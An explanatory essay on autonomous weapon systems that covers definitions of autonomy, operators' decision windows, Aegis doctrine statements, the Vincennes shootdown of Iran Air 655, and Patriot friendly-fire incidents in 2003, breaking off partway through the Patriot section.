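# Adjustable decision-making in autonomous weapons, and how commanders can understand decisions made faster than people think

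## What an autonomous weapon decides, how fast, and what it means to understand it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021) traces American weapons with some of this ability back to 1943 and Fido, an air-dropped torpedo that used underwater microphones to find German submarines and steer towards them. In the 1980s the US Army introduced Patriot, a land-based air and missile defence system, and the Navy introduced Aegis, which defends ships. Both have an automatic mode because human operators could not handle all the targets in a large raid.

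Before a mission, people can adjust how an autonomous weapon behaves by setting the types of target, the area, the length of a search and the conditions for firing. Governments discuss these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose member states agreed in 2019 that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. A commander may therefore have to answer for a choice that a machine made before anyone knew about it. How much commanders can know about such choices, and when, depends first on which choices they leave to the weapon.

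### What the machine decides

An engagement is one complete attack on a target, from detection to the weapon's effect. It involves many small decisions. A person or a machine has to notice a possible target, track it, identify it, rank it against others, choose when to fire, and steer the weapon over the last stretch. Engineers have automated each of these steps in at least one weapon. The common labels for autonomy in weapons depend on only one of these decisions, the choice of target.

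With a semi-autonomous weapon, such as a heat-seeking missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft, a person chooses the target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon completes the attack. An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets after a person activates it. One example is CAPTOR, a mine that entered American service in 1979. It sat at anchor in deep water, ignored surface ships, and released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. A supervised autonomous weapon, such as Patriot in automatic mode, also chooses its own targets, but an operator watches it and can stop it.

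The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is not always clear. The CBU-105, an air-dropped dispenser that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, releases forty small munitions called skeets, each of which can find and attack an armoured vehicle by itself. The Pentagon classes the CBU-105 as semi-autonomous because a person chooses the group of vehicles to attack, although nobody chooses which vehicle each skeet hits.

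A second set of terms describes the person's role. A human is "in the loop" when the machine does part of the work and then waits for the human to act. In SAGE, the American air-defence network of the late 1950s, computers tracked aircraft and showed which defences were in range, and operators gave the order to attack. A human is "on the loop" when the machine proceeds unless someone intervenes, as with Patriot in automatic mode. A human is "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene after activation or nobody is watching, as with a CAPTOR mine on the seabed. The two sets of terms do not correspond exactly. For example, the pilot's heat-seeking missile is semi-autonomous, but nobody is in its loop after launch.

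Work, who was US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, uses the skeets to argue against requiring a human in or on the loop at every step. The skeets attack within seconds of their release, so keeping a human in the loop would require forty operators, each watching one skeet. He adds that such a rule might push commanders towards unguided weapons, which do more damage to bystanders. The argument is strong when a person has chosen a group of vehicles a moment earlier, but weaker when a weapon searches a wide area for a long time. His own history includes an example of the second kind, LOCAAS, a small flying munition meant to hunt mobile missile launchers, which could search a box of 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders feared it would attack the wrong targets as the search grew wider or longer.

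The definitions used here follow the US Department of Defense's policy directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard view" and find that most states and campaign groups share something like it. A UN expert group settled on similar wording in 2026, with loss of life added. Lundgren and Wood object that the standard view covers too much, from landmines to missile interceptors. Narrower definitions cover too little. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no autonomous weapons.

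According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, supervised and lethal autonomous systems, which can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment. A recent example of loose terms appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, a move from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The two statements do not flatly contradict each other, because the doctrine looks ahead and the official spoke of the present. But a reader could not work out from either phrase which decisions a person would still make.

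### Three meanings of "adaptive"

Writers also use "adaptive" for three different things. To distinguish them, we can treat a weapon's control program as a rule, *a = f(x, s, θ)*, in which the action *a* depends on the sensor readings *x*, an internal state *s* (such as the program's running estimate of where the target is) and settings *θ* that people entered.

Tailoring means that people change the settings or the rule itself before the mission. The crew of an Aegis ship does this when it enters if-then rules for different kinds of radar contact. An engineer who trains a program on simulated combat and then freezes it is also tailoring, because the rule it learned does not change in flight.

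A weapon may also behave differently from one moment to the next while following the same rule. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s flew out along a set bearing and began a radar search if it found no ship at the end. The search had to cover the whole area the target could have reached at full speed since launch, so its pattern varied with the circumstances, *x* and *s*, while the rule stayed fixed.

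In the remaining sense, in-mission learning, the system alters *f* or *θ* while in use, so the same readings could produce a different action in the evening than in the morning. Lundgren and Wood argue that such a weapon almost certainly could not pass the testing that armed forces require, and that deploying it would be illegal because a country could not show in a legal review that the weapon would stay within the law. They are criticizing Taddeo and Blanchard's 2022 definition, which refers to changes in both a system's internal state and its "transition rules". Their objection seems right about changes to the rules but too broad about changes of state, since any homing torpedo updates its internal state as the submarine turns, and navies have tested homing torpedoes for eighty years.

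A commander needs to know different things depending on how the weapon adapts. For a tailored system, the commander needs to know the settings. For one that varies its behavior under fixed rules, the commander also needs to know how those rules will make it behave in the conditions ahead. If the system learns during the mission, what the commander knew at launch may no longer be true.

### The decision window

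The decision window is the time between when a decision becomes possible and when it can no longer change the outcome. For a ship attacked by a missile flying just above the waves, its length depends mostly on geometry. The figures that follow are calculated from assumed heights and speeds, not measured from any real system.

A radar cannot see a low missile until the missile rises above the horizon. From a height *h* over a sphere of radius *R*, the horizon lies at a distance of about √(2*Rh*). Air bends radio waves slightly downwards, and radar engineers allow for this by setting *R* at four thirds of the Earth's true radius, or about 8,500 km. With heights in metres, the horizon distance then comes to 4.12 × √*h* kilometres. The missile has a horizon of its own, so the two distances add up:

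*d* ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height) km

For a radar 16 m above the sea and a missile flying at 4 m, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√16 + √4), or about 25 km. The table shows how long a missile takes to reach the ship from that distance, and how much a higher radar would help.

| Radar height (missile at 4 m) | Distance at first sight | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
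| 16 m | 25 km | 82 s | 29 s |
| 36 m (taller mast) | 33 km | 110 s | 39 s |
| 2,500 m (aircraft) | 214 km | about 12 min | about 4 min |

If the 16 m radar detects twenty of the slower missiles at once, the 82 seconds available allow about 4 seconds for each.

The defenders actually have less time than this, because they must launch well before impact. Suppose they want to hit each missile at least 5 km away, with an interceptor that averages 600 m/s and so takes about 8 seconds to get there. They must then launch within about 57 seconds of first seeing the slow missile, or about 15 seconds of first seeing the fast one. With twenty slow missiles, they have just under 3 seconds for each, and less after allowing for the time the radar needs to form a steady track.

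Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to read a track, compare it with known flights and give an order. I assume ten seconds only to give a sense of scale; the real figure would vary with training, fatigue and the display. At that pace, one person could judge five of the twenty slow missiles, or a single fast one. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". Both kinds of attack leave an operator too little time to judge each missile, either because the missiles are too fast or because there are too many.

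Long quiet periods also make supervision harder. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reports that people supervising a system cannot keep up constant attention, a problem researchers have seen even in experienced air traffic controllers. One expert told Puscas of command centres where nothing happens for a long time, then something suddenly does, and operators struggle to make sense of it however good the interface. The study also describes what specialists call the automation conundrum: the more reliable an automated system is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must.

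Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is hard to train away because it is usually reasonable. An operator who has seen five hundred correct identifications has good grounds to trust the next one, and checking it will nearly always take time and change nothing. In the rare case where the machine is wrong, however, the operator's agreement adds no protection. Short decision times make this worse, since an operator with three seconds to use a veto can do little except accept or refuse everything. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) points out that backup measures can also add complexity or weaken the operator's oversight.

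### Two readings of the demand for understanding

Most people who write about autonomous weapons agree that commanders must understand them. This requirement can be interpreted in two ways, which lead to different equipment and training.

Understanding an autonomous weapon's decisions can mean following its reasoning as it happens and stepping in when the reasoning goes wrong. In *Decision-making*, a UK government concept note of May 2024, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle write that the human overseer needs to understand how the machine reached its decision. They also accept that operational data now arrive too fast, and in too great a volume, for people to process. Understanding can also mean knowing beforehand how the weapon will behave in the conditions it is about to meet and reconstructing afterwards what it did, without following its reasoning in between.

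In fast engagements, people don't have time to understand a weapon's decision as it is made. Reading an explanation takes time, questioning it takes longer, and a clearer display doesn't extend the time available. Such understanding remains possible when there is more time. Staff who plan an attack over hours can question a machine's recommendation, and a slow munition with a radio link could send back a picture and wait for an answer. Designers could have given LOCAAS a data link, but Work notes that it would have cost more and given an enemy something new to attack.

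Understanding an autonomous weapon before it is used is a demanding standard. Under Work's proposed principles, anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must have enough information about its expected performance, the doctrine for its use, the target, the surroundings and the presence of civilians. Spazian and colleagues doubt that tests can cover every problem a complex system might meet in a complex place. They add that a duty to anticipate how such systems will behave may leave people with a heavier burden of responsibility than conventional weapons do. What a commander knows at launch also becomes less useful the longer the weapon runs, because conditions change. Limits on area and duration are therefore part of understanding a weapon in this sense, because they keep it within the conditions that people have considered.

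### Predictability and understandability

Holland Michel (2020), in the UNIDIR study *The Black Box, Unlocked*, separates two qualities that people tend to conflate when they talk about "understanding" a system. Predictability is whether the system does what people expect, and understandability is whether it does so for reasons they can grasp. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as how well one can say what an AI system will do. They apply it to wrong outcomes as well as right ones, so a system that fails in a known way is predictable.

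A weapon can be predictable but hard to understand, or the reverse. For example, engineers might test an image-recognition program on many thousands of pictures of one type of tank, in desert daylight, and find that it names the tank correctly 99 times in 100. Its users can then predict how often it will be right in those conditions, but even the engineers may not know which features of the picture it relies on. The prediction becomes unreliable in conditions they didn't test, such as snow.

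By contrast, a crew could learn every step of the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile's logic: fly out, switch on the radar, search the area, attack. But if several ships were in that area, the crew could not be certain which of them the radar would find. Groups of machines can be similarly unpredictable, because simple rules in each one may combine into effects that no designer intended. Walker and Smeddle observe that even users with the source code may fail to predict an AI system's output.

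Both examples show that a weapon's predictability depends on where it is used as well as on its design. CAPTOR was highly predictable partly because its logic was narrow, and partly because the deep sea holds no civilian objects and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. The same logic would have been less predictable in a busy harbour. Spazian and colleagues likewise deny that predictability is static or universally measurable. A certificate that a system is "predictable" is therefore of little use to a commander unless it includes the test conditions.

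Article 36, a campaign organisation, argues that users need a sufficient understanding of a system because without it they lose the ability to predict its behaviour. This argument is strongest for unfamiliar conditions. Test results are enough to forecast behaviour in conditions that resemble the tests, but elsewhere people have to reason from how the system works, and they know little about that if the system is opaque.

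### Before, during and after use

Holland Michel's study also covers what predictability and understandability are each for at different stages. A short summary, *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, lists these stages as before, during and after the system's use.

Before use, predictability matters most, because the commander has to decide whether this weapon, with these settings, will stay within the law in this place. Puscas calls for a good "mental model" at this stage, covering what the system can do, how it behaves when working properly and how it may change over time. Understandability helps mainly by showing where test results no longer apply.

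During use, people can rarely follow the reasoning behind a single shot, but they can still ask whether the situation is the one they planned for. To act on the answer, according to Puscas, they must be able to observe the system's status, know how it behaves, and influence it. For example, an operator who learns that friendly aircraft are about to enter the defended airspace can take Patriot out of automatic mode. The news may arrive many minutes before any missile appears, so the operator has time to decide. Much of the live control that people still have in fast engagements consists of deciding whether the machine should stay in its present mode.

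Understandability becomes especially important after a weapon is used. Spazian and colleagues write that investigators must establish why the system behaved as it did and why its effects followed, and whether the people responsible had reasonably anticipated those effects and taken reasonable steps to prevent undue harm. In Work's view, commanders should act on any evidence that a weapon is not performing as expected. He lists possible causes of an unintended attack, including faulty design, inadequate testing, poor training, bad intelligence and enemy interference. These causes can look identical from the outside. An investigator can tell them apart only with a record of what the sensors received, what the settings were and what the operator saw, so someone must decide before the mission what the system will record.

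Even with a good record, it may remain unclear who is responsible. Spazian and colleagues describe a "known unknowns" paradox: it may be impossible to hold a commander responsible for a technical fault that nobody could have specifically foreseen, yet everyone knows that all autonomous systems fail at some point, and that knowledge could count as a warning.

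## Aegis: ship defence by rules written before the fight

Aegis is the combat system that links the radar, computers and weapons of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. The Navy tried it on a test ship before first deploying it aboard USS Ticonderoga in 1983, and by 2018 more than eighty American warships carried it. Its designers settled how the radar and missiles work, but each ship's crew writes many of the rules that determine what Aegis does when a possible threat appears. The crew writes these if-then rules months ahead and can reread them before a fight, which may leave only seconds for each decision.

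### From radar track to launch

An engagement starts when the radar picks up an object and the system opens a track, which is a running record of the object's position and movement. A computer called Command and Decision merges data from different sensors into one file for each object. Operators then select a weapon, and a second computer works out when to fire and where the missile will meet its target. The whole sequence takes seconds, according to *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an article for the Navy laboratory that tests Aegis.

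Before anyone selects a weapon, the crew has to identify the object. The radar measures height, speed and course, which very different aircraft may share. The ship also uses a system called IFF, for "identification friend or foe", in which it sends an electronic challenge and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. A reply in a military mode suggests a military aircraft, but the lack of a reply proves little, because a hostile pilot can switch the transponder off. An operator can enter or change the identity of a track, which then appears on the ship's displays.

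Aegis also matches weapons to threats. Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which builds the system, described the options in The War Zone's interview *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*. The ship can fire a long-range missile early, try to hit the launching aircraft before it fires, or wait and use another weapon. In his account, the software makes these pairings, and operators can review and overrule them.

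### Doctrine statements and the four modes

A doctrine statement is an if-then rule that the crew enters to fix how the system reacts to tracks of a given kind. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper by a serving commander, lists the conditions that a statement can test:

- where the track is (range, bearing and altitude)
- how it moves (course, speed, whether it is approaching and how close it will pass)
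- its identity and its IFF reply
- whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water

When a track meets the conditions, the statement determines how much the computer may do on its own. In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) describes four modes. At the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, he watched a crew fire at simulated targets in each mode. The last column below gives the times he noted.

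| Mode | What the computer does | What a person must do | Time to fire in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track | Work out the shot and fire | Under a minute |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the shot | Decide and fire | Less than half the manual time |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of the shot | Take a positive step to fire | Not given |
| Auto-Special | Targets and fires | Nothing, but can stop it | A few heartbeats |

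One ship can use several modes at once. A captain might apply Auto SM to aircraft and Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which give less warning. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat-system manuals, describes doctrine as something people enter by hand to adjust the system's automated reactions to threats and surroundings.

Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training centre, told Scharre how ships prepare. Months before a deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts doctrine statements for the threats it expects, and the captain approves them. On arrival, the crew switches the statements on with the weapons disabled and checks whether anything in the area would have triggered a shot. Some statements are for periods when there is time to examine each contact. Others are grouped so that one button activates them all in response to a mass attack. Only the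 captain, or an officer the captain has authorised in writing, may activate doctrine. Galluch was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, as long as it was tested and ready.

### The same ship in two places

Real doctrine statements are secret, so the four rules below are invented, including every threshold. They show how a captain might change the settings between the open ocean and a stretch of sea under a civil air route, where airliners fly above 1,500 m.

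| Invented rule | Conditions | Open ocean | Under the air route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sea-skimmer | Airborne, approaching, below 100 m, faster than 250 m/s, no friendly IFF reply | Auto-Special within 40 km | Auto-Special within 20 km |
| 2. Hostile aircraft | Airborne, approaching, labelled hostile | Auto SM within 80 km | Semi-Auto within 40 km |
| 3. Unknown aircraft | Airborne, approaching, labelled unknown | Semi-Auto within 80 km | Manual |
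| 4. Civil traffic | Above 1,500 m, inside the route, civil IFF reply | Not in use | No automated step, whatever rules 1 to 3 require |

Rule 1 stays fully automatic in both places because airliners don't fly that fast so close to the water. The shorter range gives the crew a little time to catch an error. The ship first detects the slower missile in the earlier decision-window calculation at about 25 km, so waiting for it to come within the shorter range uses roughly 16 of the 82 seconds available. Rules 2 and 3 return decisions to people, since most aircraft near the route will be harmless.

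Rule 4 protects airliners, but it would also protect an attacker who flew along the route with a civil code. A captain who reads the rule can see that risk and decide whether to accept it.

### Command by negation and the means of stopping

Under command by negation, subordinates act on their own judgement and their superior intervenes only to stop them. In *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* (2011), Vice Admiral J. D. Williams recommends this principle for missile defence because a ship may have "mere seconds" to engage. The ship cannot wait for a distant headquarters, Williams explains, so its captain may need the authority to fire. Auto-Special applies the same principle to a machine, since Aegis fires unless someone stops it.

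The system then acts unless someone objects, so the person in charge has to notice a mistake in time. Calabrese told The War Zone that Aegis can show operators probabilities, or the rationale for its decisions, so that they can overrule those they disagree with. In the same interview he said there is "really no time for the operator to be in the loop". The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because a rationale on a screen only helps someone who has time to read it. Both also come from the manufacturer, which has an interest in presenting its automation as necessary and well supervised.

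The most dependable way to stop Aegis is a key called the Fire Inhibit Switch, which an officer can use without reading anything. It cuts power to the launchers while it is at red or out of its slot, whatever the software orders. In the demonstration Scharre watched, the officer with the key turned it to green for each shot and back to red straight after, even in Auto-Special. The crew could also destroy a missile in flight, and did so within seconds of Galluch's order.

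Montgomery concludes that this deliberate human break makes Aegis semi-autonomous in practice. That is true if the key stays at red until someone has judged the track. But if a captain under mass attack leaves the key at green with Auto-Special on, Aegis is a supervised autonomous weapon.

She also thinks the break is becoming dangerous. Her paper opens with a fictional destroyer whose crew has less than five seconds' warning of supersonic missiles, and whose weapons are locked. Galluch thought manual control works well against one or two missiles, but that a watch of ten or twelve people can miss some when many arrive from different directions. They disagree mainly about how much warning a ship will have that a fight is coming, since the crew can activate prepared doctrine in seconds.

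All these stops depend on people aboard. In the US Army interview *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre rejects the argument that Aegis is a precedent for unsupervised weapons. He says the comparison would hold only if a crew set Aegis to Auto-Special, pointed the ship at enemy territory and got off. When Scharre put that case to Captain Galluch, Galluch had no ready answer. Galluch then talked through years of modelling and live tests, but predicted that even with that testing, the first such weapons would produce an accident like that of USS Vincennes.

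### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains his report, with reviews by General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

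Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats that morning. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, throwing books and equipment off the consoles. Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with airlines. The ship's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away, heading towards the ship.

| | What the recordings show | What the crew told the captain |
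|---|---|---|
| Identity | Replies only in IFF Mode III, with the code that the control tower had assigned | An Iranian F-14 fighter |
| Height | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | Descending |
| Position | Inside the 20-mile-wide air route, about 3 miles from its centre | Off its route and moving into an attack position |

The F-14 label came from one momentary signal and stayed even though the signal never reappeared. An operator challenged the aircraft from a separate IFF console and saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had aimed the challenge at the area around the airport, and the console stayed aimed there as the airliner flew on. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

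Captain Will Rogers told his headquarters that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. At 20 miles he held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. About a minute later, the sailor who coordinated the air picture began to report that the aircraft was descending. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first report, Rogers gave the order to fire, and the missiles hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship. Just over seven minutes had passed between detection and the decision to fire, but Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

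Crist's review suggests that some of the crew were hardly using the computer data, whereas the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported at the time that the crew had misinterpreted it. The coordinator's console would have shown the aircraft climbing, so Crist concluded that he could not have been reading from it. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested the term "scenario fulfillment" to describe how a person who is sure of what is happening rejects what does not fit and perceives what does. The coordinator had no doubt that an F-14 was attacking, and witnesses said he was yelling by the end.

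Recent events supported that story. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft 150 times, including Iranian military aircraft 125 times and airliners only twice. The airliner's speed did not help to distinguish it from an F-14. It was flying at 383 knots, which is slightly above the usual speed of a climbing Airbus and within the range of speeds for an F-14 on patrol.

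The display also made the error harder to catch. Rogers and his senior officers followed the battle on four large screens, which could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared on a small readout at each console. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence had a readout directly in front of him but passed on the reports of a descent without looking at it. He testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the people who made the reports.

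Rogers was practising command by negation. He watched the gunboats and left the air picture to this adviser, in whom he had great confidence. The adviser was his best air-defence officer, and Rogers had moved him to a seat beside his own. That left a less experienced officer in the post that should have provided a check. Crist thought Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen the effect of this move.

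The reviewers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield, ignoring warnings and low enough to attack even without descending. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. The timing supports Crist, since Rogers had held his fire at 20 miles despite the F-14 label and the unanswered warnings. But it isn't proof, because the aircraft was also nearing the range at which he would lose his chance to fire.

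### Would more automation have helped?

Scharre attributes the accident to human error by a crew overwhelmed with information. In his account, the crew was fighting a gun battle when an F-14 and an airliner left the same airport close together, and the crew confused the two tracks. He argues that a computer would not have been overwhelmed, and that a system following well-written doctrine should not have fired at an aircraft on a civil route with its transponder on.

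The inquiry supports part of this. Witnesses described an internal voice circuit so busy that people struggled to get messages across, and Rogers was trying to follow two fights. But the second aircraft, whose type the censors removed from the published report, took off about seven minutes after Flight 655, roughly when the missiles struck, so the crew can't have mixed up two departing aircraft in the minutes before. Overload also doesn't fully explain the adviser's mistake. The correct height was in front of him, but he accepted a colleague's report without checking it against the machine, which is the reverse of automation bias.

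Whether doctrine would have held fire depends on the conditions it tested. Under the invented rules above, rule 1 would not have applied to Flight 655, which was flying at about 4,100 m and 197 m/s. Rule 2 tests the identity label. Once the crew had mistakenly entered the aircraft as an F-14, a hostile type, rule 2 would have made the computer prepare a shot and, in Auto-Special, fire it.

Rule 4 would have blocked the shot, but a captain in the Gulf in 1988 had reasons not to use such a rule. Investigators recorded that Iranian military aircraft had used every IFF mode and sometimes followed civil routes. Crowe argued that a civil IFF reply would not have cleared the aircraft, and that even without the F-14 label it would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile".

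Crowe made more modest proposals. He wanted the large screens to show whether a contact was climbing or descending, and to separate vital information from the rest. A word such as "climbing" beside the track, where Rogers was already looking, would have contradicted the shouted reports without relying on a transponder. The inquiry's evidence supports automating this kind of display more strongly than it supports using a rule to determine when to fire.

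### The Red Sea since 2023

In 2018 Scharre wrote that nothing similar had happened on an Aegis ship in nearly thirty years. He took this as evidence that a careful organisation can run a dangerous and complex weapon safely. He credited constant practice, senior officers who feared another Vincennes, and crews who did not trust the automation blindly.

Conditions became much harder from October 2023, when American destroyers in the Red Sea began shooting down missiles and drones that the Houthi movement launched from Yemen. In December 2024 US Central Command announced that the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg had mistakenly shot down an American F/A-18 fighter there. Both aviators survived. One accident in a long campaign does not show that Aegis crews have become careless, but the unbroken record can no longer be cited as evidence.

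The doctrine statements that these ships used are secret, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a person ordered a shot or the computer fired it in Auto-Special. They therefore can't use the campaign to determine whether captains now rely more on automatic fire, as Montgomery thinks they must.

### What readable rules give a commander

A captain can work out from a written rule how Aegis would respond to a hypothetical aircraft. The captain can also ask officers who know the region to look for harmless traffic that would meet the rule's conditions, and the crew can run the rule against real traffic with the key at red. After an accident, investigators can compare the recorded track with the rule. The Vincennes investigators had second-by-second data on every contact, and their technical experts examined which doctrine the crew had entered and enabled. The public cannot repeat that check because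 the section on combat systems doctrine is blank in the published report.

The recordings were also incomplete, because technicians could not extract data from the display system used by the captain and his senior officers. The tapes included the airliner's height but not everything those officers had called up on their screens. This is a serious omission for a system that relies on command by negation, because the main human decision is whether to intervene, and that decision depends on what people saw.

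Rules become harder to understand as their number grows. Four rules make six pairs that might conflict, which a captain can go through in a few minutes, but twenty rules make 190 pairs. If the crew can switch each of the twenty on or off separately, there are over a million combinations. Galluch's crews test how their rules overlap and group them into packages, which reduces the number of combinations they actually use. But Montgomery found that Aegis operators lack confidence in the automatic mode, partly because they don't understand how the rules interact. Her evidence is thin, though it comes from an interview with a former air-defence instructor at the Navy's surface warfare school.

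Even clearly written rules can depend on radar data that nobody can check by reading the rules. The condition "below 100 m" works only if the radar measures height correctly. Montgomery notes that turbulent air and coastal clutter can make a radar show contacts that don't exist or miss ones that do, and that the Aegis radar's error rate is classified. Watermolen reports that machine learning now helps filter noise from the radar data. A captain may therefore understand every doctrine statement on the ship without knowing why the filter kept one faint contact and discarded another.

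There is no fixed limit on the number of rules, but a practical test is whether the captain can predict, without running the software, which statement will govern a given track and what Aegis will do. A captain who can't do this must rely on the crew's tests, which cover only the traffic and weather they were run in.

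## Patriot in 2003: operators who could not tell when the machine was wrong

An Aegis captain can at least read the rules the ship will follow, but the crews who ran the US Army's Patriot system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq relied mostly on criteria that came with the software. Within eleven days, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar. People had the authority to prevent both shootdowns.

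### How Patriot sorts what it detects

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers sit at radar screens. The computer classifies each track by its flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply, and displays a matching symbol. A soldier uses a joystick to "hook" the symbol and begin identifying the object. For a ballistic missile, the screen also shows the launch point and the predicted point of impact. To see whether the object is moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, the soldier has to press a tab called "track amplification data".

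In semi-automatic mode, the computer prepares the engagement and a person must authorise it. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless a person stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where mistakes are more likely. Its automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, and operators had few points at which they could influence an engagement.

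When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance ruled out automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because people could not work through a ballistic missile engagement in time. Hawley thinks the Army came out of the war complacent and began to rely on automatic mode too much.

Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in 2003, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's signal. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board counted eight certain successes and one probable success. Both friendly aircraft were lost after the system classified them, or something near them, as a type of missile that crews were allowed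 to shoot.

### Three incidents in eleven days

| | British Tornado | US F-16 | US F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local date and place | 23 March, Kuwait | 24 March, near Najaf | 2 April, near Karbala |
| What happened | Patriot shot it down | Its pilot fired on a Patriot radar | Patriot shot it down |
| Mistaken classification | Aircraft as anti-radiation missile | Patriot as enemy missile system | Aircraft as ballistic missile |
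| Time to decide | About a minute | Not given | Seconds |
| Deaths | Two | None | One |

The Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base. When it began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming directly at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, received no reply and fired.

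The crew had few ways to check the computer's classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. In an MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) judges that this relay was too slow to settle the question in time. The crew could also have waited, and the RAF's board of inquiry thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may lose its radar, and the Army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system.

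The RAF board listed several contributory factors, including the classification criteria. Programmers had made these criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, but the board thought the criteria should have been tailored to the known threat from Iraq. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The investigators found no negligence and blamed the misidentification on a failure of the aircraft's transponder.

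In the F-16 incident, the pilot made the mistaken decision. A Patriot radar locked on to the jet about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board records that the Americans believed they were attacking an enemy missile system. Patriot radars had locked on to other aircraft too. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who reported that crews had manoeuvred hard, dropped chaff to confuse the radar, and called control aircraft to get Patriot batteries to break their lock.

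It is unclear what the Patriot crew was doing. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that they had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic, which would mean nobody was supervising it, but this is unconfirmed. A defence official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) said there were no casualties because the radar was at a distance from the rest of the battery.

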